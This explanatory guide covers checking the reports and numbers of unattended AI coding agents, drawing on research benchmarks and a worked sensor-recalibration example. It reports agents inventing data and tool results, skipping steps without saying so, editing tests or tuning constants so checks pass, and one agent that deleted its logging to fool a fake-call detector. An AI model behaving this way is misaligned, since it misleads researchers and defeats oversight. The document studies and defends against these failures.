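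The trial run is a good time to test the procedure. The user can kill the run halfway, force a summary with Claude Code's `/compact` command, and ask the agent which files are finished. If the answer is wrong, the instructions need more work before the ten-hour run, though a single correct answer is only weak evidence that they are adequate.

### The killed 1,200-file run after a compaction

Suppose run `cal-07` dies at line 840 again, with 800 results on disk, and the harness compacts the history soon afterwards. The summary, whose numbers all come from the terminal, contains the sentence "Files 1–840 recalibrated successfully; continue from file 841."

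An agent that trusted the summary would restart in the wrong place. If it reads the ledger and repeats the check, it has this record instead:

| Time | Event | Exit code | What the agent can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | `bash job.sh` started | None yet | Nothing; the run is in progress |
| 16:00 | `bash job.sh` ended | 137 | The run failed; all results are unverified |
| 16:20 | File check ended | 1 | 400 files are missing, starting at file 801; the other 800 passed |

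The agent corrects its notes, which now read: "Run cal-07: 800 results checked at 16:20. Files 801–1,200 still need processing. The earlier figure of 840 came from the log and was wrong." Once it has dealt with the memory problem, it restarts with the 400 missing files.

If another compaction happens before the restarted job ends, the summary may again describe the job as nearly or completely finished. The ledger will still show a "started" line without an exit code, so the agent has to check the job's status in Slurm. Once the job has ended and the file check returns zero, the agent can mark the 1,200 files as accounted for.

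## Reading the agent's report: invented data and omitted steps

Once the recalibration ends and the file check returns zero, the sensor group knows that each of its 1,200 inputs has a current result or a listed failure. The check doesn't show how the agent got the values. Suppose five raw files were corrupt, and the agent changed the script to generate plausible temperatures for them. The five results would pass the check because they would have the right names, the right length and the current run identifier.

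The group then depends on the agent's report. Apart from repeating false claims inherited from a session summary, a report can depart from the work in three ways:

| Departure | Example in the sensor job | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents data | The script fills corrupt files with typical temperatures | The script and the raw files |
| The agent skips a required step and doesn't mention it | The agent never compares the results with a reference station | The written plan and the list of commands |
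| The agent describes an action or a tool result that never occurred | The agent reports a passed test that it never ran | The session record |

### Reports based on empty files

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks designed so that an agent could complete them only through misconduct. Each model ran in a simple agent that could run code, write files and end a task by calling either "done" or "quit". Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%). When less serious faults are included, 34.2% of results were unreliable.

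In one task with missing data, the agent had to write a maintenance report from a file of sensor readings that contained only column names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave a vibration level and a bearing temperature, named four machines that were not in the data, and drew up a maintenance schedule. The script that generated the readings looked like an ordinary preprocessing script, so someone skimming the file names would probably have missed it.

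Yang, Liu and Xu then ran the three missing-data tasks three times per model under two prompts, one with instructions not to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty, and one without those instructions.

| Outcome | Stopping forbidden | Ban removed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent generated synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Agent did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

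Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, repeats these figures correctly but describes the second condition as one in which the agents "could report a failure". This slightly overstates what the second prompt said, since it removed the ban on failure without telling agents that failure was acceptable. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing a ban, and explicit permission might have a larger effect.

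Without the ban, agents invented data about as often but were much more likely to admit it. Among the runs with synthetic data, the undisclosed share fell from 36% to 6%. Three further runs disclosed the substitution only partly. Counting them as undisclosed raises the share of all runs from 3.2% to 7.9%, still far below the 20.6% with the ban. Disclosure matters because a researcher can discard synthetic values that the agent has labelled. Simulated data is also legitimate for testing code, as long as nobody presents it as measurements.

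Under the ban, six of the seven models generated data in every run of two tasks and in no run of the third, which supplied a week of real readings. GPT-5.2 generated none in any of its 18 runs, although the paper's abstract states that all seven models did. The 57% average therefore combines observed rates of zero and 100%, depending on the model and the kind of gap, and is not the chance that a given agent will invent data. There were only three missing-data tasks, so other kinds of gap could give quite different results. The researchers also annotated the runs themselves without measuring how well they agreed.

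### Fabricated results in two physics benchmarks

Agents also invent results when they could have done the work. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce analyses from the Large Hadron Collider. An agent had two and a half hours to simulate particle collisions, apply the published selection rules and predict how many events would pass. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 then examined the files and session records of 364 runs to find out where the submitted numbers came from.

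The judge classified 6% of the runs as fabricated. Some agents submitted fallback numbers written directly into the code. Others replaced the simulation with an improvised random generator, or used the published values after their own simulation selected no events. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, produced most of these submissions, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had near-perfect pass rates.

A pass didn't always mean the numbers were the agent's best. In one run, Opus 4.7 noticed that the simulation treated an invisible particle as visible and corrected the code. The corrected simulation didn't finish in time, so the agent submitted numbers from the faulty first attempt. The judge passed the run because the numbers came from a real simulation. To catch this, a reader has to check which version of the code produced the final figures.

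*gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) reports similar problems in eight modelling tasks from gravitational-wave astronomy. In four of them, Haiku 4.5 submitted stub programs with hard-coded error figures and no working model. Stronger models made subtler substitutions. Opus 4.7 checked its waveform model on only 20 validation samples instead of the full set, and several agents replaced the required error measure with a simpler one. A separate program recalculated the scores, so the agents' own figures didn't affect the benchmark's results, but they could mislead a laboratory that relied on them.

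The prompts may have encouraged some of this. The example prompt in *gwBenchmarks* told the agent not to stop until it had printed a completion phrase, and it included no phrase for reporting failure. For an agent that couldn't build a model, writing a stub was one way to finish.

### Steps that are missing from the work

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AUTOMAT, a benchmark built from 85 claims in ten papers. An agent received a claim, the paper and sometimes the original code or data, and had up to 72 hours on a cluster to produce evidence for or against the claim. Experts had written down the necessary steps, which the agent couldn't see. An AI evaluator compared the agent's files and logs with those steps and gave a score from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success.

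Claude Code with Opus 4.6 succeeded on 53% of the claims, the best result, and Codex with GPT-5.4 on 23%, the worst. When the agents had to reconstruct a procedure mainly from the paper's text, almost all attempts failed except some by Opus. The evaluator also labelled what went wrong:

| Agent | Incomplete procedure | Overconfident assessment | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 47.1% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
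| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 20.0% | 9.4% |
| Purpose-built agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 | 41.2% | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 7.1% | 5.9% |

These are shares of all runs, including successful ones, and one run can have several labels. Huang and colleagues don't give the shares for failed runs alone. For Codex, the figures imply that between 56% and 86% of failed runs had an incomplete procedure, but for the other agents the possible range is too wide to be useful.

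"Incomplete procedure" covers skipped steps, such as leaving out the calculation that lets a crystal's atoms settle into position. The label applies even if the agent disclosed the omission. "Overconfident assessment" is closer to a false confirmation, since it includes agents that declared success after the calculation had failed. GPT-5.4 left the most procedures incomplete but was the least likely to be overconfident, so an agent that often fails can still be comparatively honest about its failures. Circular reasoning includes copying a value from the paper into the code and then claiming to have confirmed it.

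The purpose-built agent used the same Sonnet model as one of the Claude Code settings, but a new session assessed the results after the calculations ended. Its assessments were overconfident about half as often. This is weak evidence, because the two agents also differed in other ways and experts agreed only moderately with the evaluator's labels. Still, starting a new session to write the report takes little effort.

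A detailed log may still omit the agent's failures. Islam and colleagues searched the change logs of thirteen agents for 21 phrases that usually accompany negative results. Nine of the agents' logs contained none of these phrases, though some of those logs ran to thousands of words. An agent could have described a failure in other words, but it seems unlikely that nine agents had nothing negative to record after trying dozens of models.

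The same benchmark shows why a minimum number of steps is a poor criterion for completeness, since an agent can meet it with attempts that contribute nothing. Agents had to try at least 20 modelling approaches per task. In 32 of the 87 records, the agent stopped at exactly 20, and in a typical record the later attempts were no better than the earlier ones.

### Flaws that the agent found and did not fix

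In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents carrying out entire research projects. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields and withheld the papers' conclusions. Eight combinations of harness and model attempted each task, for a total of 800 runs. At the end of each run, the agent had to review its own report. Another agent then compared the reports with the code, logs and data.

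In 82.5% of the runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its review and still reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting heating and cooling demand. Its abstract opened with the claim that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent called this headline finding "uninterpretable" in its review, yet it didn't retrain the network or withdraw the claim.

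A person could have caught this error by reading the report to the end. With reports like this, it makes sense to read the limitations and the agent's review before the summary, then check whether each objection led to a change.

Other faults are not visible in the report. Fei and colleagues found that 60.5% of the runs included a claim that no computation in the run supported. In 72.1%, the code didn't match the method described in the report. Such claims were about equally common in all eight systems, but the frequency of invented results varied a lot. Invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max.

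A stronger model therefore seems to reduce outright invention, as it did in the collider tasks, where the agent could do real work. But with the empty sensor file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented readings in all six repeated runs, whether or not the prompt allowed it to stop. A low fabrication rate on feasible tasks may not predict well what a model does when the data are missing.

The 82.5% figure is less certain than it looks. Fei and colleagues don't report how well the judging agent agreed with human experts on each type of fault, and they have less confidence in the group of labels that includes this one. Overall agreement was good on a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most of the tasks were also open-ended research, whereas a batch job with a fixed rule leaves less room for a doubtful conclusion. Even in a batch job, though, the agent might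 never write its doubts down without a compulsory review.

Errors in the work don't always reach the report. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analyses that contain points where the evidence is invalid and the agent should stop. Experts examined 32 cases where an agent had gone wrong at such a point. In 17, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action in its report. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. Across all such decision points, agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports an estimated 47% of the time (interval 31% to 61%). An error in the log is a reason to look for its effects in the report, but it doesn't prove the conclusion wrong.

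Agents can revise a conclusion when someone requires it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five draft papers written by agents and reproduced all the reported numbers, but raised 40 objections, mostly about interpretation. In one draft, control tests with scrambled data produced changes as large as those from the real data. The agent had written a rule for such a case before seeing the results, but didn't apply it in the abstract. After the review, it restated the main result as not established. The agents also added planned tests that they had left out of their drafts.

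All 40 objections led to at least partial changes. The series is small and has no comparison group, but it suggests that the review must be able to block the report. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the misleading abstract, because its numbers were reproducible.

### Tool results that no tool produced

An agent can request several commands at once, and Claude Code runs them in parallel. If one fails, the harness may cancel the others, which then return nothing or a short cancellation notice. According to *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), the model sometimes invents plausible output for the cancelled commands, such as a test result.

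The page, which is independent of Anthropic, cites reports on Claude Code's GitHub site for this account. In issue 63538, the model invented tool output and a user instruction after a partly cancelled batch. In issue 63884, Opus 4.8 began describing results before the parallel tasks had finished. Issues 64247 and 64047 concern the cancellation itself. Users reported that the problem went away when they switched back to Opus 4.7.

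These reports describe a believable sequence of events, but they don't establish how often it happens. The page's owner also sells a handbook about false claims of completion, which is a reason for some caution. The page lists cases where the model reports a file as written but the contents don't match when the file is read again, but it gives no issue number for this problem. The same mismatch could occur if the agent wrote to the wrong folder or a later command overwrote the file.

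The session record usually shows whether a result is real or invented. The harness stores the output of a real command as a separate entry, while an invented result appears only in the model's own text. After a cancelled batch of commands, the agent should rerun each one separately before using any of the results. To confirm that a file exists, it should read the file again.

The record is only useful if the agent can't change it. Zhou recounts an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a coding agent that could modify its own code. The agent scored higher the less often its model faked tool calls, and a script detected the fake calls by a marker in the log. The agent removed the logging and received a perfect score, but its model kept faking calls.

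### Instructions that permit failure

The missing-data experiment suggests two separate instructions. One should permit the agent to report failure, because forbidding it led to concealment. The other should prohibit substitute data, because most of the models invented data even without the ban on stopping. The sensor group could add this to its main instruction file:

```text
- An incomplete job with an accurate report is an acceptable result.
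- Never fill missing or unreadable data with estimated, simulated
  or example values. List the file in failed.txt instead.
- End the job with DONE or FAILED.
- Start the report with three lists: planned steps you did not do,
  steps you did differently, and doubts about any result.
- For every other claim, name the command and the output file.
```

The second way to end the job, reporting failure, is important for unattended runs. If a loop like the one in Anthropic's tutorial stops only when the agent writes "DONE", the agent can end the job only by claiming success. The loop should also stop when the agent writes "FAILED".

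Zhou used similar wording in a system for analysing X-ray observations, where the prompts tell the agents that declaring a failure carries no penalty. When weaker models repeated a published analysis, the system recovered 12 of 14 quantities and reported the other two as not measured. Zhou didn't run the system without this wording, so its automatic checks on reported numbers may explain the result instead.

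An agent that is allowed to fail may give up on a problem it could have solved. The group's existing rule of three unsuccessful attempts at the same problem limits this risk. Requiring a reason for each failure also helps, because a person can judge whether "file ends after 12 rows" is a better reason than "file was difficult to read".

The group can also test its own agent by giving it copies of the job that each contain an empty or corrupt file. If the agent reports the fault correctly in all 20 of 20 independent trials, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

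### Matching the report to the record

To find invented data and actions, the group has to look for evidence of what the agent's report claims. This check misses any step that the agent skipped and never mentioned, so the group also has to look in the record for each step of its written plan.

1. Copy the session record and `ledger.tsv` to a place the agent can't write to.
2. Split the report into single claims. For each one, find the command that produced the evidence and the file that contains it.
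3. Go through the plan and find the command for each required step. Compare any gaps with the agent's list of steps it did not do.
4. Look at what the agent changed in the code after the trial run.
5. Search the session record for doubts and failed checks, and see whether the report mentions them.

If the group marked the approved version of the script with the Git tag `approved`, two commands cover most of step 4:

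```bash
git diff approved -- recalibrate.py
grep -nEi "random|synthetic|placeholder|dummy|mock|fallback" *.py
```

The first command shows every difference from the approved script. The second searches for words that often accompany invented values. It will also match legitimate uses, such as a random sample for a spot check, and will miss a made-up table of numbers with an ordinary name.

Suppose the agent reports: "I recalibrated all 1,200 files and repaired five with missing readings. The average correction was 0.43 °C. The results agree well with the reference station." A constructed example of the comparison looks like this:

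| Claim | Evidence to look for | What the group finds |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 files recalibrated | A file check that returned zero after the last run | The check returned zero |
| Five files repaired | Changes to the script | New code fills the missing readings with the sensor's monthly average |
| Average correction of 0.43 °C | The command that computed the average | The command read only the first batch of 100 files |
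| Agreement with the reference station | A comparison command and its saved output | Neither exists |

The five repaired files contain invented data and belong in `failed.txt`. The average needs recalculating over the 1,195 remaining files, and the agent still has to make the comparison with the reference station. Five listed failures are within the group's limit of 12.

This comparison takes time, and in a job with thousands of commands nobody can check every claim. The group should start with the claims that would change its conclusions or appear in a publication. An AI reviewer can help with the rest if it has access to the files. In the study by Fei and colleagues, an AI judge that could open the files found 81% of the faults that human experts had identified, while one that saw only the transcript found 64%. When Yang, Liu and Xu tried automatic scoring, its accuracy stayed below 85%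 even with a checklist for each task. A person should therefore confirm any faults the reviewer reports, and should check the most important claims by hand even if it reports none.

A claim can have a source and still be wrong. Zhou cites an evaluation of Kosmos, a research system that links each statement in its reports to a notebook or a paper. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of 102 such statements to be accurate. In the sensor job, a real command produced the 0.43 °C figure, but it had read the wrong set of files.

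## Testing whether the numbers are right

The values can be wrong even when every claim in the agent's report matches the session record. If the sensor script has the reversed offset described earlier, the job ends normally and every file passes the file check, because the sign of the offset doesn't change the exit code or the files' names, lengths or labels.

The group needs a test oracle to find this error. The agent's own passing tests are a poor substitute because they can contain the same mistake as the code.

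### Tests that the agent wrote or could see

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how an agent's faulty code affects the tests it writes next. They collected incorrect programs that five fairly small models had written for general programming tasks. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when written in the same conversation and 25% when written in a new one.

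Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose the least obvious fault in each task, but the difference went in the same direction for all five models. If an agent has to write the tests, it should work from the written specification, in a session that doesn't contain the code.

The tests written after the code ran at least 95% of its lines on average, whichever model wrote them. They probably reached most of the faulty lines but checked for the wrong answers, so high coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) is poor evidence that the code is correct. Low coverage is still a warning sign. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent that reported its tests as "generated and verified" when they covered only 31% of the program's branches.

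Some test files written by agents check very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 attempts by agents to fix software bugs. The agents' test files contained more statements that print values than assertions, which raise an error when a condition is false. A file that only prints values exits with status zero, which signals success, even if the values are wrong. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing test files changed the number of bugs fixed by at most 13 out of 500 per model, which was not statistically significant.

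A test can also pass for the wrong reason. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a bug in Django, a web framework, where the command to flush output (send on text held in a buffer) had no effect. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and checked that a flush had occurred at some point. One agent's patch passed because it flushed after every write, even though the flush command still had no effect. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the command, the patch failed.

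Tests written by other people have a similar limit if the agent can see them. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 119 tasks from 98 scientific software projects in 20 fields. Agents could run public tests while they worked. The researchers then ran hidden tests that changed, for example, the data size, boundary conditions or coordinate order.

| Agent | Average score on public tests | Average score on hidden tests | Tasks that passed every hidden test |
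|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| Codex, Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

Opus 5 had the highest success rate of the eight agents and Qwen3.5 the lowest, but they scored the same on the public tests, so a researcher who saw only those tests could not have known which agent was better.

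The researchers sorted the failures by hand into four types. Across the eight agents, there were 639:

- In 211, the repair was incomplete or did not fit the rest of the software.
- In 177, the agent had the science or mathematics wrong.
- In 153, the repair worked for the visible case but not for others that follow the same principle.
- In 98, the agent treated a symptom without finding the cause.

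For Opus 5, the counts were 21, 24, 11 and 2, plus four runs that failed for technical reasons. Several tasks concern units and signs. In one, a chemistry program changed its grid's units but did not convert a density threshold to match.

Giving the agent extra scientific background did not reliably help. Of 91 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with the background and 33 without it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 with it and 15 without it. Xu and colleagues do not claim that either difference is statistically significant.

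### Writing and testing finite element programs

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined how well models write scientific code and how the models check it. Their 17 tasks use the finite element method, which divides an object into small pieces and approximates how each one deforms or moves. The tasks range from updating the stress in a permanently deformed metal bar to simulating a vibrating three-dimensional structure. The tasks cover 11 distinct problems, some of which appear two or three times with different amounts of supporting code.

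In the first part of the study, 15 models wrote each program in a single response, without running it, with five trials per task. A program succeeded if its outputs matched those of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs. The same models separately wrote tests, and a good test had to accept the reference program and reject versions with known faults.

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, in 87.1% of trials, and DeepSeek V4 Flash least often, in 32.9%. The models ranked differently on tests. Only 49.9% of Fable's tests were good, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs in 54.1% of trials but came third for tests, with 74.3% of them good. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the model that writes the best code also writes the best tests.

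Difficulty varied a lot between tasks. On one mesh-generation task, 14 of the 15 models succeeded in all five trials. On a task about the mathematical functions that describe a triangular plate element, only four of 75 attempts succeeded.

### Pass@3 and Pass³

An average success rate of 50% could come from a model that always solves half the tasks or from one that solves every task half the time. Two measures help to distinguish these cases. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ is the chance that all three do. For a task with *n* trials and *c* successes, the estimates are:

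Pass@3 = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, 3) / C(*n*, 3)

Pass³ = C(*c*, 3) / C(*n*, 3)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose three of five trials succeed, a success rate of 60%. There are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to choose three of the five trials. Only two trials failed, so every group of three contains a success, and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

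With only five trials, these estimates are rough. If the true success rate were exactly 60%, the chance of at least one success in three runs would be 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%, and the chance of three successes would be 0.6³ = 21.6%. Hamdi and colleagues average the estimates over all 17 tasks, which makes the overall result steadier.

In the second part of the study, six of the models could run and revise their code, with a limit of two hours and two million tokens per trial. They worked in SimpleAgent, a harness that offers only Python and a way to submit, and in OpenHands, which adds a file editor, a command line and a web browser. The table gives all scores as percentages.

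| Model | Pass@3, single response | Pass@3, SimpleAgent | Pass@3, OpenHands | Pass³, single response | Pass³, SimpleAgent | Pass³, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 65.9 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 72.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
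| GLM-5.2 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 71.2 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4 | 80.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 27.1 |

Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent got at least one of three attempts right on 96.5% of tasks (Pass@3) and all three right on 77.1% (Pass³). A laboratory that could recognise a correct program would therefore almost always get one from three attempts, but if it accepted all three without checking, at least one would be wrong about 23% of the time.

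Being able to run code usually helped, but it did not make GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent. Time and token limits ended 83 of the 510 OpenHands trials, compared with nine in SimpleAgent, and this explains some of the lower OpenHands scores. Some OpenHands agents also used their internet access to download material from an earlier public version of the benchmark, which may have helped them.

### Six ways the agents' own checks failed

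The agents submitted 249 programs that failed the independent evaluation, although they had done some checking of their own on every one. Hamdi and colleagues used language models to classify the faults in those checks, and one submission could have several.

| Fault | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D solver only on a regular cube; it failed on a distorted mesh |
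| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and took this as evidence that the whole solver was correct |
| The code and the expected answers shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected stresses |
| The agent changed the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its faulty output |
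| The agent changed the code after its last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after the tests had passed; the new version gave negative values for a quantity that can't be negative |
| The test was too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would have passed |

The two most common faults occurred together in 55% of cases. Both are common partly by definition, since a check that misses an error has usually left out the case that would reveal it. The researchers did not classify the checks in successful submissions, and those checks may have been just as narrow, so these figures don't show how much the success rate would have risen with better testing.

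The labels are also uncertain. Three judging models agreed on the full set of labels for 104 submissions, and a fourth model decided the other 145. Agreement was highest for code changed after the last test (a kappa of 0.88) and lowest for lenient tests (0.55).

Submitting code that was changed after its last test is the easiest of these faults to prevent. It occurred 14 times in SimpleAgent and once in OpenHands. SimpleAgent accepted a submission if the most recent run had returned exit code zero, but it did not check that the submitted code was what had run. Comparing hashes of the tested and final scripts would reveal any change.

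### Separate agents for coding and testing

Hamdi and colleagues then tried splitting the coding and testing between two agents. The coder wrote the program, and the tester wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but not read its source code. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, sent the coder written feedback, and alone decided when to submit.

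With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, they were 91.8% and 84.7%.

This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers did not match the amount of computation. They tested Astra and Fable alone only in the single-response setting, where Astra's Pass³ was 68.8% and Fable's was 79.4%. The improvement could therefore come from running and revising code, from the extra computation, or from the separate tester. The researchers call for a comparison with equal computing budgets.

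The tester also approved some wrong programs. Of the 170 submissions from the two pairings, 16 failed the independent evaluation. Separating the roles is a reasonable precaution, but the group would still need reference values of its own.

### The same wrong answer five times

Accepting a result because several runs of an agent agree can fail, even though it seems easier than an independent check. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows why. Four models each tried to fix 50 software bugs, five times per bug. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run but fixed the bug in only 44% of runs, a result Jarmak also reports.

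For 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted five patches and all five failed the project's tests. The same happened for 33 bugs with Llama 4 Maverick, seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mehta calls this "silent semantic failure". Stronger models now exist, so the rates may be lower for current agents.

The five wrong patches for a bug were usually similar. In one case, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted some data to another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and added a warning. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. A second model would have confirmed the first one's mistake, so a reviewer from another provider may not be fully independent.

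Mehta acknowledges that the project's tests are an imperfect standard. A test that wrongly rejects correct patches would make it look as if the models had repeatedly failed, which could explain some of the eight bugs that no model fixed.

Prompts did little to help. GPT-5's success rate was 44.4% without either instruction, 46.0% when it had to explain its understanding of the bug before editing, and 44.0% when it had to write a failing test first.

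An agent asked to look for errors may change code that is already correct. Mehta repaired some of the bugs in advance but still gave the agents the original bug reports. Every model then edited the correct code in at least 60% of its runs. If the sensor group asks an agent to check a finished script, the group should compare the script's output with the known answers again afterwards.

### A tuned number in a cosmology program

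Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, gives a detailed account of errors in one scientific project. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, a physicist supervised Claude Code as it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The established program CLASS-PT supplied the reference values. Nguyen's log lists 15 issues:

| Type of issue | Number | Example |
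|---|---|---|
| The agent implemented an algorithm wrongly | 7 | Linear instead of logarithmic spacing of a grid |
| Wrong convention or unit | 3 | An extra factor of *h*³ |
| The design could not represent the physics | 2 | Damping that was the same in every direction |
| Wrong coefficient | 1 | Incorrect factors in a correction for small-scale effects |
| The agent tuned a number to pass the tests | 1 | A correction factor of 0.27 |
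| Unsuitable test | 1 | Relative errors where the reference value crosses zero |

The agent resolved ten of the fifteen issues alone by comparing its results with the reference. The physicist's observations helped it resolve two more faster, and the other three needed the physicist's judgement.

The extra *h*³ closely resembles the reversed offset in the sensor job. In cosmology, *h* is the expansion rate of the universe in scaled units, about 0.67, so *h*³ is about 0.3. Multiplying a whole curve by 0.3 leaves its shape unchanged, so a comparison of shapes can't detect the mistake. According to the main text, the physicist noticed that the magnitude was wrong, but the appendix lists this issue among those the agent resolved alone.

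The wrong design took up the most time. For 33 sessions, the agent adjusted coefficients while six of the predicted curves were off by 8% to 86%. Each change improved one curve and made another worse. A general prompt to reconsider the design did not help. When the physicist explained that the damping depends on direction, the agent rebuilt that part of the program in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

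Two curves still missed the 1% target. The agent tried a range of values for a correction factor and found 0.27 made every test pass. The project had a written rule against "fudge factors", but the agent treated the number as a free parameter in an existing formula. The physicist asked what the number meant in the theory, and the agent confirmed it had no source. Setting the factor to zero made errors exceed 1% even in curves that had been accurate before, which showed that the factor was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The correct formula took three lines of code and needed no tuned number.

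Nguyen argues that the factor would have given wrong predictions for any other set of cosmological parameters. The project already included tests at other parameters, but something else exposed the problem, and the paper reports no measured error at those parameters.

This is one project with one supervisor, and the log doesn't record who proposed each repair, so the account of who deserves credit relies partly on the physicist's memory. The project still shows that agreement with a reference is weaker evidence when the agent has adjusted numbers to achieve it. The group should ask for a source for every constant in the final script.

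### Choosing a numerical check

Each of the usual checks can detect some errors and miss others.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical solution | Wrong equations, signs, units or coefficients | Errors that disappear in the simple case |
| Published values | Errors anywhere in the calculation | Errors at settings that nobody has published |
| Convergence study | Steps that are too coarse; faults in the numerical method | An accurate solution of the wrong equation |
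| Conservation laws and symmetries | Lost mass or energy; mistakes in direction or order | Wrong results that still obey the law |
| Recovery of an injected signal | Processing that removes, shrinks or shifts a real signal | A constant error that affects all the data equally |
| Independent reimplementation | Coding mistakes in either program | A misunderstanding shared by both |
| Repeated runs | Effects of random numbers, timing or leftover data | Any error that happens every time |

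An analytical solution is an exact answer derived mathematically, usually for a simple case. One program in the coder-tester experiment matched the analytical solution for a uniformly stretched material to within about 10⁻¹¹ but was still wrong. The tester found failures with other loads and meshes, and the coder corrected one of the formulas.

A symmetry check then revealed a second error. If every point on the edge of an object moves by the same amount, the points inside should move by that amount too, but in this program they did not. The cause was a wrong derivative. The next version passed all 27 of the tester's checks and the independent evaluation.

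Published values are useful for checking results when no exact solution exists, but the agent may find them and copy them into the code, as some agents did in the materials science benchmark described earlier. The group can avoid this by withholding some of the values from the agent.

A convergence study repeats a simulation with smaller and smaller steps. Suppose halving the step twice changes the result from 10.80 to 10.20 and then to 10.05. The differences are 0.60 and 0.15, so the observed order of the method is log₂(0.60 / 0.15) = 2. If the textbook order is also 2, the method is probably working as designed. If the second difference had been only half the first, the code would probably contain a fault. But a program that applies a force in the wrong direction can also converge at the expected order, to a wrong answer.

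The researcher can add a known signal to real data, run the whole analysis, and check whether the signal comes out with the right size and timing. This is a good way to find out whether a noise filter also removes real events.

A second program is only as independent as the person or model that wrote it. If both authors work from the same ambiguous sentence, they may make the same mistake. The check is better if one works from the original equations and neither sees the other's code.

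### The reversed offset in the 1,200 files

Suppose the correct calibration for one type of sensor is 1.02 × raw reading − 0.47 °C, and the script adds 0.47 instead. A raw reading of 20.00 should become 19.93 °C, but the script gives 20.87 °C. Every result from this type of sensor is 0.94 °C too high.

| Check | Result with the reversed offset |
|---|---|
| Exit code | Zero |
| File names, number of rows, run identifier and hash of the calibration table | Pass |
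| Temperatures within a plausible range | Pass |
| Second run of the same script | Pass; the values are identical |
| Correlation with the correct values | Pass; the correlation is exactly 1 |
| Injected rise of 1.00 °C in the raw readings | Pass; the output rises by 1.02 °C, as it should |
| Comparison with known values | Fail; every value is 0.94 °C too high |

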